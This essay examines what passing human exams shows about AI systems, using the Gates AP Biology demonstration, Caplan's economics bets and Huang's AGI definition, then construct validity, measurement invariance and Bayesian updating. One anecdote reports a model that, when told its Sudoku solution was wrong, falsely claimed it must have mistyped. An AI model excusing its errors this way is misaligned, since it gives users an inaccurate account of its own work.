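# What passing an exam shows about an AI system, and why such milestones mislead

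## Exam milestones and the people who changed their minds over them

An exam-style milestone is a human test or contest that someone names as the sign that a machine has gained a broader ability, such as reasoning or understanding. Games like chess served as milestones for much of the twentieth century. More recently, people have tended to pick school, university and professional exams. Several of those people had money or influence, and they changed their minds about artificial intelligence (AI) when a machine passed. It is hard to say whether a pass justifies such a change, because the exams were written to test people.

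### Bill Gates and the biology exam

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had been meeting the staff of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, since 2016. OpenAI was building language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue and can use that skill to answer questions or write essays. In *Episode 02* of his podcast Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates (2023), he recalled dismissing the early technology as "kind of an idiot savant". He later told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had been "very skeptical", according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024).

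In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American secondary-school students take at the end of a university-level course. According to his March 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, the AI had to be able to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He chose this exam because he thought it tested critical thinking about biology as well as memory for facts, and he would count success as a true breakthrough. He expected to wait two or three years, and on the podcast he said he had looked forward to spending that time on HIV and malaria.

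OpenAI came back within months. In early September, about thirty people watched at Gates's house as a model worked through the exam. It got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert marked the paper and gave it a 5, the top score. The group then asked the model something unrelated to biology, what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He concluded that he had just seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that he first saw in 1980 and that Microsoft built its fortunes on. GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* opened with the challenge and the 59 out of 60.

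Two years later, on a Microsoft Research podcast, Gates explained more fully what he had thought a 5 would prove. He had doubted that language models could learn as a person does from a biology book, and then use the knowledge "not only to pass a test but also to create new medicines". He thought a 5 would mean that the model had stored biological knowledge in a form it could use. That claim goes far beyond the score, because an AP exam doesn't test the ability to create medicines. He also mentioned a mistake that the essay leaves out. The model got one question completely wrong that night because it was weak at mathematics, but it had done so well until then that the audience kept assuming the mistake was their own.

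Gates's condition about unseen questions is harder to check than the score. Sal Khan runs Khan Academy, an education non-profit with a large library of AP Biology questions. He told Gates on the 2023 podcast that OpenAI had approached him before the demonstration and asked to use the library "to either evaluate or train". Khan did not say which OpenAI did. If it trained the model on the library, the training data included questions very similar to the exam's. Students also practise on such questions, but a student gets through a few hundred, while a developer can train a model on every published question.

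Gates was more guarded in the essay than the anecdote suggests. He warned that the models of the day recommended hotels that did not exist and got mathematics wrong because they struggled with abstract reasoning. He expected developers to largely fix these faults within two years. He also wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought "strong" AI, able to do everything a human brain can, substantially closer. So whatever the exam had settled for Gates, it had not convinced him that strong AI was near. He still considers the stakes high, and in a post covered in Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026), he predicts that AI will bring "one of the most turbulent times in human history".

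### What the exam certifies

Gates was right that the AP biology exam takes more than recall. The College Board, the American organisation that runs the AP programme, divides the exam into two 90-minute sections, each worth half the score. The first has 60 multiple-choice questions, some in sets of four or five about the same material. The second has six questions with written answers. In the two long ones, worth nine points each, students have to interpret and evaluate experimental results, and one also requires graphing. The other four, worth four points each, cover scientific investigation, conceptual analysis, the analysis of a model or visual representation, and data analysis.

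AP scores run from 1 to 5. A 3 or better usually counts as a pass, and many American colleges give course credit or a place in a more advanced class for a good score. Gates equated a 5 with an A or A+ in a college-level course. A college that grants credit is predicting that the student will cope with the next biology course. That prediction tends to hold partly because students have experience and abilities that the exam doesn't test. The typical candidate has spent a year in a classroom, handled laboratory equipment and asked for help when something made no sense. She can also count and knows when she is guessing. Examiners don't test for these because nearly everyone who sits the exam has them.

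An exam of this kind is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something we care about but can't measure directly. The college uses the score to estimate readiness. Gates used the same score to judge a machine's ability to absorb and apply knowledge, which it may measure badly even if it measures readiness well.

Milestones differ from both benchmarks and capability thresholds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An exam can become a benchmark once developers run their models on it and publish the scores, but a benchmark doesn't need a pass mark, and a rise from 60 to 70 per cent may interest engineers without changing anyone else's mind. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which someone would decide or act differently. For example, a clinic might let a system sort patients by urgency, or a government might restrict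 its sale. Gates set a modest threshold when he told OpenAI that he would pay no attention until its model could get a 5.

### Paul Allen's science exams

Gates's co-founder at Microsoft, Paul Allen, had chosen the same sort of test some twenty years earlier. His company Vulcan paid for Project Halo, which aimed to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. In the pilot, in the early 2000s, three teams translated about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal logic by hand, and their programs then answered AP-style chemistry questions that the teams had not seen. The best program did about as well as a student who gets a 3. That is ordinarily a pass, so a machine had passed part of an AP exam, but few people took this as a sign that machines could reason in general. Everyone could see that the knowledge had come from the hand translation,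 which had cost about $10,000 a page.

Allen remained cautious about human-level machine intelligence. In a 2011 essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, he argued that it would have to wait for a much deeper scientific understanding of the mind. He kept funding work towards it, and in 2014 he founded the Allen Institute for AI, whose Aristo project tried to pass the science exams that New York State sets for schoolchildren. In the institute's open contest in 2015 and 2016, the winning program scored just under 60 per cent on eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. By 2019 Aristo was using language models and scored above 90 per cent on the eighth-grade exam and above 83 per cent on the twelfth-grade one. Those scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Aristo's builders stated this restriction, and called the result a milestone on the way to machines that read and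 understand. Allen had died in 2018, so nobody knows what he would have thought of the result.

### Bryan Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubted AI's abilities and had a good betting record. The Guardian headlined a 2023 interview with him *This economist won every bet he made on the future*. In January 2023, after a colleague assured him that existing AI could beat most of their students, he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics. Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, which Caplan called "even worse than I expected."

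Caplan drew a broad conclusion from this D. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, who was then studying trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, bet against him. Caplan agreed to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing by 30 January 2029, allow it one attempt at each, and mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett would win $500 if the AI got an A on at least five.

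OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and one of Caplan's readers ran the same midterm through it. It earned 73 points, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and a mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted. He first suspected that his own blog post about the exam was in the training data. Friends told him it was not, but he still had doubts, so he tried GPT-4 on the midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams, and it got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe until he had touched the wounds.

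He did not concede the bet at that point, although people sometimes say he did. He gave himself a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to repay. By April he told The Guardian that he could reasonably expect to lose. His view had changed in three months, on a bet that was to run for six years.

Caplan published the whole marked script. GPT-4 got full marks on only two questions, both about arguments that a named author had made in print (Paul Krugman in one, Steven Landsburg in the other). It did worst, with 3 and 4 out of 10, where it had to work out the economics of a case: whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, and why flaws in the credit market should make a selfish person keener to stay in school. In Caplan's judgment, it failed to apply basic supply and demand to the first of these. These marks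 could suggest that GPT-4 was recalling arguments rather than reasoning, though it also earned 17 and 15 out of 20 on the two longest questions, which called for applied economics too. A student with the same marks would also have received an A, and eight questions are too few to show whether GPT-4 was recalling or reasoning.

Another economist, who teaches at the University of Rochester, got a very different result that April. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* describes how he tested the models on nine questions from recent finals in his second-year course, worth 90 points in all. The older ChatGPT scored zero and GPT-4 scored four. GPT-4 had looked like the top student in the class on one economist's undergraduate exam and a hopeless failure on the other's, so what passing an economics exam shows depends heavily on whose exam it is.

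### Jensen Huang's definition

Gates and Caplan each treated an exam as evidence of something further. In 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, proposed using test performance itself as the standard. At a Stanford economics forum that March, someone asked him how long it would take to build computers that think like humans. Huang said it depended on the goal, and guessed that if the goal was to do well on every test people could give a computer, the industry would reach it within five years. He said that systems could already pass bar exams but still had trouble with specialised medical tests such as those in gastroenterology. Later that month he suggested that software could count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it did very well on a set of tests, or perhaps 8 per cent better than most people.

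Huang had a practical reason for this. Engineers need a target they can recognise when they hit it, and he pointed out that scientists disagree about how to describe the workings of the human mind, so AGI might be much further off under other definitions. But his definition makes any system that passes the tests generally intelligent, whatever people later discover it cannot do. Everyone else still uses the term in its ordinary sense. A year earlier, Gates had defined AGI as software that can learn any task or subject, and had said that it did not yet exist. A system might meet Huang's definition and fail Gates's, and an investor or a minister who heard only that AGI had arrived would not know which definition it had met.

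### Three claims that a pass may support

People who cite a passed exam may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The system can do this test.
2. The system has the ability behind the test, such as reasoning about biology.
3. The system has crossed a threshold that matters for action.

A pass comes close to proving that the system can do the test, provided that the marking was fair and the questions were new to it. Caplan's second exam was a sensible check on whether the questions were new. Even then, a pass supports only a narrow claim, as the Rochester result shows.

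The claim about the ability behind the test needs an argument as well as a score. Psychologists who design tests call the strength of that argument construct validity. Gates himself supplied some of the contrary evidence. He told Khan on the podcast that the model that could interpret experiments could not do Sudoku, and that when he pointed out a wrong solution, it replied that it must have mistyped. A person who gets a 5 in biology may also be bad at Sudoku, but would seldom blame a wrong solution on a typing mistake. Caplan took GPT-4's A as a reason to raise his odds that the next version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could illustrate his graphic novel. That inference makes little sense as a claim about GPT-4's grasp of economics, but more as a guess about how fast the whole field was moving, which is perhaps the more useful thing to learn from an exam.

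Someone can accept that a system has an ability and still deny that it has crossed any threshold that matters. GPT-4's top mark changed Caplan's mind about what AI could do in exams but left his view of the economy roughly unchanged. He still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet and to take decades to have its full effect. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his later bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, the world economy is plausibly at least four times its 2024 size or at most half that size. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

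Khan had a similar experience. In the College Board podcast interview *Sal Khan*, he remembers watching OpenAI's model answer an AP Biology question and explain why the other options were wrong, and thinking that the old dream of a tutor for every student was now much closer. In the same interview he says that he probably put too much weight on AI at first, and that a tool helps only if students engage with it, which depends largely on their teachers. The model's biology answers may all have been excellent, but whether a school should reorganise its lessons around such a model also depends on pupils and teachers, whom the exam did not test. Sébastien Bubeck, an AI researcher at OpenAI, made a related criticism about medicine on the Microsoft Research podcast. He called the United States Medical Licensing Examination a great test for humans but a poor one for AI, because its questions are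 the wrong ones for judging whether a system is ready to diagnose.

These examples all show the danger of reading too much into a pass, but people have also made the opposite mistake. While at Microsoft, Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of the GPT type could never reason. He brought Gates an example that he was sure no language model could handle. Gates suggested trying it on the model he had just seen at his house, and it solved the problem on the spot. This single success was strong evidence because Bubeck's claim was that no such model could do it, and one counterexample is enough to disprove that kind of claim. The same success would have been weak evidence that the model could reason about any problem it was given.

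Caplan's first error was also of this kind. He took a D as a sign that AI was mostly hype. The grade was a fair measurement of one model at one moment, and the next model was about three months away. How much a score, high or low, should change a belief depends on how surprising that score would be if the belief were false. Caplan's appeal to base rates left little room for any score to change his mind. One reader objected in a comment on his original post that a forecaster who always expects a new technology to disappoint will be right at least 95 per cent of the time, but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

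## Theory: what must be true before a test score shows an ability

Gates could read the model's answers but could not see the biological knowledge he took them to reveal. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. A psychologist who claims to have measured either needs a reason to think that the scores reflect it. In 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee to decide what a test's developers should investigate before they publish it. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, set out the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), and later theorists have mostly built on that paper or argued with it.

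### From a score to a construct

Cronbach and Meehl described four kinds of validation. In predictive validation, an investigator gives the test, waits, and checks whether the scores correlate with something she cares about. A block test may predict who will do a job well, even if the employer has no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks. Concurrent validation is similar but without the wait. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can check whether the same children do well on both. In content validation, the investigator defines the whole range of tasks that matter and shows that the test samples it fairly.

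Construct validation is for cases where no outside measure or list of tasks fully captures the quality being studied, called the construct. Gates wanted to know whether a machine could absorb and use knowledge, which is a construct. If he had only wanted to know whether it could answer AP Biology questions, content validation would have been enough.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). A psychologist can report that correlation without dispute, but if she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. She can test the critic's idea by threatening the students' finances instead of their grades. If X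 measures academic ambition, it should predict sweating less well under that threat.

Further imaginary results suggest that X measures proneness to anxiety. Fraternity brothers rate high scorers as more tense (a correlation of 0.45), painful electric shocks disrupt high scorers' thinking more (0.55), and X correlates fairly well with an established anxiety scale (0.68). Patients with anxiety states have the highest average score of four diagnostic groups. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Any one of these results could have another cause, but proneness to anxiety would account for all of them.

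Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and eventually to things people can observe. A psychologist validates an interpretation of a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking them. Successful predictions of different kinds are stronger evidence than many similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the test's developer may take a chance on which one to change. People who only use the test don't have that freedom, and for them Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test.

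In 1955, they defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The words "of people" matter here because the whole network around test X came from studying people, and parts of it depend on things a language model doesn't have, such as palms and fraternity brothers. The network around "can reason about biology" is also based on people. Teachers know roughly what else to expect from a student who reasons well about an experiment, because they have met many such students. If a model gives the same answers, they don't yet know what else to expect from it.

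### Validating a use, not a test

Cronbach and Meehl had doubts about calling a test valid. Strictly, they wrote, one validates only "a principle for making inferences", and a single test can support some inferences and not others. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built a general theory on this idea. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", which new findings can raise or lower. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), he objected to treating the types of validity as substitutes for one another, and wanted validators to also consider the social consequences of using a score. For example, scores on a school-readiness test may predict which children will struggle, but a school that keeps low scorers back a year also needs evidence that the extra year helps them.

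This is now the official view of the American testing profession. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly, requires anyone who interprets a score in a way the test's developer never supported to supply evidence for that interpretation. Under this rule, Gates had to show that an AP score was evidence about a machine at all. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, by O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin, cites evidence that test users have difficulty understanding even ordinary score reports.

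### AP Biology, one inference at a time

Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, turned this view into a practical method. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, summarises the method as stating the claims made with a score and then evaluating them. Kane sorts these claims into four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision), each of which rests on an assumption that might be false.

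Scoring turns the candidate's answers into a mark, and assumes that the mark reflects their quality. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, lists the usual evidence: how the examiners wrote and tried out the questions, and how they chose and trained the markers. Most of this applies to a machine too. A multiple-choice key works the same way whoever fills in the answers, and an outside expert marked the model's written answers. It would have been better to have a second marker, and to mix the model's script with students' scripts so that neither marker knew which was which. Someone would also need to decide what a program that produces only text could submit in place of a graph.

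Generalisation is the step from performance on this paper to performance on all the others that the examiners might have set. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, ties this range of possible tasks to the syllabus and distinguishes it from the broader domain beyond the syllabus. Examiners support the inference by sampling the syllabus systematically, setting enough questions, and checking that different questions and different markers rank the students similarly. Sixty questions is quite a large sample, since a candidate who could answer 90 per cent of the possible questions would get at least 59 right only about once in 70 attempts.

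But that calculation treats the 60 questions as a random draw. If the model's training data contained some of them, or close copies, which AI researchers call contamination, the questions were easier for it than a random draw would have been. We can't tell from Khan's account whether this happened, but a newly written exam, like Caplan's midterm for a new course, would help settle it. Rewording the questions would also help. A student who understands osmosis can usually still answer when an examiner swaps salt for sugar, but we can't assume the same of a model.

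Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the exam to performance outside it. For students, researchers can check whether high scorers do well in later biology courses, and how closely the exam's tasks resemble real ones. A short exam can also be enough for students because they tend to misunderstand a topic in familiar ways, which a few good questions will expose. Gates extrapolated from a 5 to new medicines, but he had no record of what previous models with a 5 had gone on to do in a laboratory. The model's answer to his guests' extra question, about the father with a sick child, was the right kind of evidence because the question was not part of the exam. But it was only one answer, and the people who judged it were already impressed.

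The last inference leads to a decision, and assumes that people who act on the score will do better than if they had ignored it. A college can test this by comparing students who skip the introductory course because they got a 5 with students who took it. Brennan links this inference closely to consequences, so the evidence it needs depends on the proposed decision. Gates decided to take language models seriously, which would have done him little harm if he had been wrong. A hospital that wanted the model to advise patients would need to study the advice it gives them.

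Strong evidence for one inference does not support the others. The model's score of 59 out of 60 was strong evidence for generalisation, if the questions were new to it, but even 60 out of 60 would have added almost no support for the extrapolation to new medicines.

Messick named two faults that can invalidate these inferences. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a written biology exam can require candidates to plan an experiment, but it can't show whether they would notice a spoiled sample. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unconnected with the construct. Cronbach and Meehl mention a data-interpretation test that measured reasoning, but its scores also depended heavily on how willing students were to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. Similarly, a wordy mathematics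 exam penalises pupils who are still learning English.

Nerves and slow handwriting lower a student's score but are irrelevant to the ability being tested. With a machine, we should worry more about practice on published questions, which raises the score. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a check for this from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with her score, the higher score reflects a real gain, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of what she can do in school. A developer could apply the same check to a model by training it on old AP biology questions and seeing whether it gets better at any biology that doesn't look like an AP question.

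### The same score in two populations

A 5 means something to a college because of what students with 5s are usually like. That knowledge carries over to another group of test-takers only if the test works the same way for them, a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain it with a standard model of how a score arises:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

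Here $X_i$ is a test-taker's score on question $i$, and $\xi$ is her true level of the construct, which nobody can see. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the score to expect when $\xi$ is zero, so it reflects how easy the question is. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the amount by which the score rises with each unit of the construct, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else, including luck. Measurement invariance holds for a group $g$ if

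$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$, where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same chances of getting any given score, whichever group they come from.

A model that has read every biology textbook might break this condition. It may have a far higher intercept than students do on questions of fact, and could then match a student's total with less of the ability that the examiners care about. Among students, factual knowledge and understanding go together well enough that a question of fact is a fair clue to understanding. Percentiles have the same limitation. If a model does better than 90 per cent of candidates, we know how it ranks against them, but not that it has the same abilities as students with similar scores.

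We also can't interpret a non-human's low score as we would a person's. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that psychologists have thoroughly validated on people. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, and we learn very little about how intelligent it is.

To test for invariance, psychologists estimate the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and compare them. This requires a sample from each group, and it is unclear what would count as a sample of machines. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a handful of originals. Some researchers instead run a single model many times and treat the runs as a population. Under either approach, one model taking one exam, as at Gates's house, provides too little data to estimate the intercepts or loadings.

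### Is it a category mistake?

Sühr and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died. They call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. Philosophers would call this a category mistake, which means ascribing a property to the wrong kind of thing.

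They argue that test developers fit a test's questions and scoring to a particular human population, which doesn't include models. The construct, meaning the trait a test is supposed to measure, may not transfer to models either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives. Their main example is personality tests. People's average scores lie near the middle of the scale, and so do those of a program that gives the same answer to every question, because the developers word some items in reverse. A model's averages can therefore resemble people's without showing a human-like personality, though some researchers have taken the resemblance as a sign of one. The loadings, which measure how strongly answers are related to a trait, also differ. In people, open-mindedness accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in answers to an item about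 being inventive; over 100 runs of GPT-4, it accounted for about 6 per cent.

This is a good argument against personality profiles of chatbots, but it has less force against exams. A model can't score 59 out of 60 in biology by giving the same answer to every question. The exam put the claim that the model could answer such questions at real risk of being proved wrong, as Sühr and colleagues say a good test should.

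The heart-rate monitor comparison also makes their case look stronger than it is. We know what a heart is and that a robot arm lacks one. We don't know in the same way that a language model lacks any ability to reason about biology, and Sühr and colleagues concede that they can't prove even that models lack a personality. They define the error as reading the score as the human trait without validating the test afresh on the new subjects. That makes it an unsupported inference rather than a real category mistake, because further research could support or refute it.

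Researchers still have reasons to use human exams. An exam is a sample of tasks, and someone who wants those tasks done can learn directly from the results. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models trained on the same data. Models have often kept their rankings when researchers rebuilt a test set from scratch, although their percentage scores changed.

Tests designed for AI would need validating too. Burden would like evaluators to report the level of difficulty a system can handle, such as the largest maze it reliably solves, because a score of 80 per cent means little until we know how hard the mazes were. That is a better measure, but someone still has to show that it predicts anything beyond mazes. Sühr and colleagues describe an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers cite its correlation with other benchmarks as evidence that it measures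 general intelligence. The scores might correlate only because bigger models with more training data do better at everything.

### Borsboom's causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test rather than of how its scores are interpreted, and a test either has it or doesn't.

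The objection to Cronbach and Meehl is that a network of correlations can't establish what a test measures. If we define intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, having wealthy parents might fit the definition. Even a high correlation between a test score and an ability doesn't show that the test measures that ability. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* also calls for giving up nomological networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain things.

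The causal account suits machines well. A program that had merely stored the answer to every AP Biology question would get a 5, but the test would not have measured its grasp of biology, because no such grasp produced the answers. Gates's demonstration couldn't rule this out, because one system with one score provides no variation to trace back to a cause. But researchers can vary a model much more easily than a student. Sühr and colleagues, who adopt Borsboom's definition, point out that experimenters can alter a model's training data or internal parameters and see whether the scores change as the theory predicts. For example, they could train two copies of a model on the same practice questions and give only one of them the biology textbooks. If both got a 5, we should doubt that knowledge from the textbooks had produced the score.

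Borsboom's account also separates validity from invariance. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high in one room still measures temperature there. Similarly, an exam might measure understanding of biology in both students and machines, even if a score of 5 indicated less understanding in a machine.

The requirement that the attribute exist is hard to check. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and establishing the difference took decades of experiments. A clinic choosing software this year can't wait that long to learn whether machines reason. Kane's approach seems more useful for that purpose, because the clinic can find out whether a score predicts good results in its own work without first settling what reasoning is.

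### A stricter standard for machines?

A student who gets a 5 doesn't have to prove that an understanding of biology caused the score, so it can look unfair to demand so much evidence for a machine with the same score. Psychologists often fail to provide such evidence even for people. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

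Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a test-taker actually does. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models worry almost exclusively about good performance without competence. They also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which solves a problem in an unhuman way can't be competent. A lookup table of memorised sums doesn't make a program competent at addition, but a general method does, even if no person adds that way.

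Critics can also judge machines against an idealised picture of human performance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to grammar tests, where a sceptic may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse people's mistakes as slips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

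These criticisms are fair, but they don't remove the need for validation. An individual student doesn't have to prove that a test works for her, because colleges have learnt what its scores mean from thousands of earlier students. Examiners lack that evidence when they give a test to a new group, even a group of people. No responsible examiner would give young children a university entrance test and interpret the scores in the usual way, and psychologists routinely check whether a test works the same way for men and women or for native and non-native speakers. Machines are a new and very unfamiliar group, so tests need to be validated for them too. But people who insist on this for machines while trusting unvalidated tests of human personality are being inconsistent.

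By the same rule, failing an unvalidated test doesn't establish that a system lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which a failure misled researchers. In one experiment, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

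## Theory: how far a passed test should move a belief

Nobody had validated the AP Biology exam for machines when Bill Gates watched a model score a 5. Validation takes years, and most people who hear about a pass form an opinion long before it is finished. They can still work out how far to change their beliefs by roughly estimating how often a system with the ability would pass and how often a system without it would.

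### The likelihood ratio

Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it. The rule works with odds, so a 10 per cent chance becomes odds of 1 to 9:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no ability}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{no ability})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{ability})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no ability})}$$

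Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system can reason about biology, and that a system with this ability would pass the exam 95 per cent of the time. Students without the ability seldom pass, so suppose their pass rate is 2 per cent. With these figures, the likelihood ratio is 47.5, and a pass raises the belief from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent.

Now suppose that a machine without the ability would pass half the time, because it has read so many similar questions. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.9, and a pass raises the belief only to about 17 per cent. A fail lowers it to about 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 machines, 100 would have the ability, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 without it, 450 would pass, so only 95 of the 545 passes would come from machines that can reason about biology. If the 900 had been students, only 18 of them would have passed.

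These inputs are illustrative. Gates and a sceptic could agree on the 10 and the 95 per cent and still end up at 84 and 17, because they disagree about how often a machine without the ability passes. There is reason to suspect that rate is high. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark. For example, a model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice medical questions but be worse at helping doctors decide. To measure the rate directly, researchers would need machines known to lack the ability, and they would need a better test to identify them.

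### When a fail misleads

The 95 per cent is also disputable, because it assumes that the examiners gave the system a fair chance. Suppose a bad prompt or a missing tool cuts the pass rate of capable systems to 60 per cent, while the rate for other systems stays at 50 per cent. A fail then lowers the belief only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

"Elicitation" is AI researchers' term for getting a system to show what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that on some tasks in which a model acts over many steps, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model. More time to think can also change a model's answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow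 sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks".

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has the same problem with its tests of hacking and programming. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model may use. The longest tasks reach the cap first, so a fail on them may only mean that the cap was too low. AISI found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI found that a higher cap helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and barely helps where feedback is late or missing.

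It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, by having them list every move. They began to break down at seven or eight disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed this to the format, because the same models almost always succeeded at 15 disks when they could write a short program instead. The original researchers replied that the models had not run out of room to write their answers. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that token limits were not the main cause. These findings are compatible, because the models could write down the method, which is in many programming textbooks, but could not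 carry it out step by step for a few hundred moves. Their failure was good evidence about their ability to carry out the method but poor evidence about whether they knew it.

### Why passes and fails must balance

Before an exam, nobody can rationally expect the result to move their belief in a particular direction. If they did, they should have moved it already. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it follows from a basic identity of probability:

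$$P(\text{ability})=P(\text{ability}\mid\text{pass})\,P(\text{pass})+P(\text{ability}\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

The machine in the example has a 54.5 per cent chance of passing, which would raise the belief to 17.4 per cent, and a 45.5 per cent chance of failing, which would lower it to 1.1 per cent. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 10 per cent, the same as the starting belief.

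Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to look virtuous. Their evidence was worthless because they would have reached the same conclusion however she had lived.

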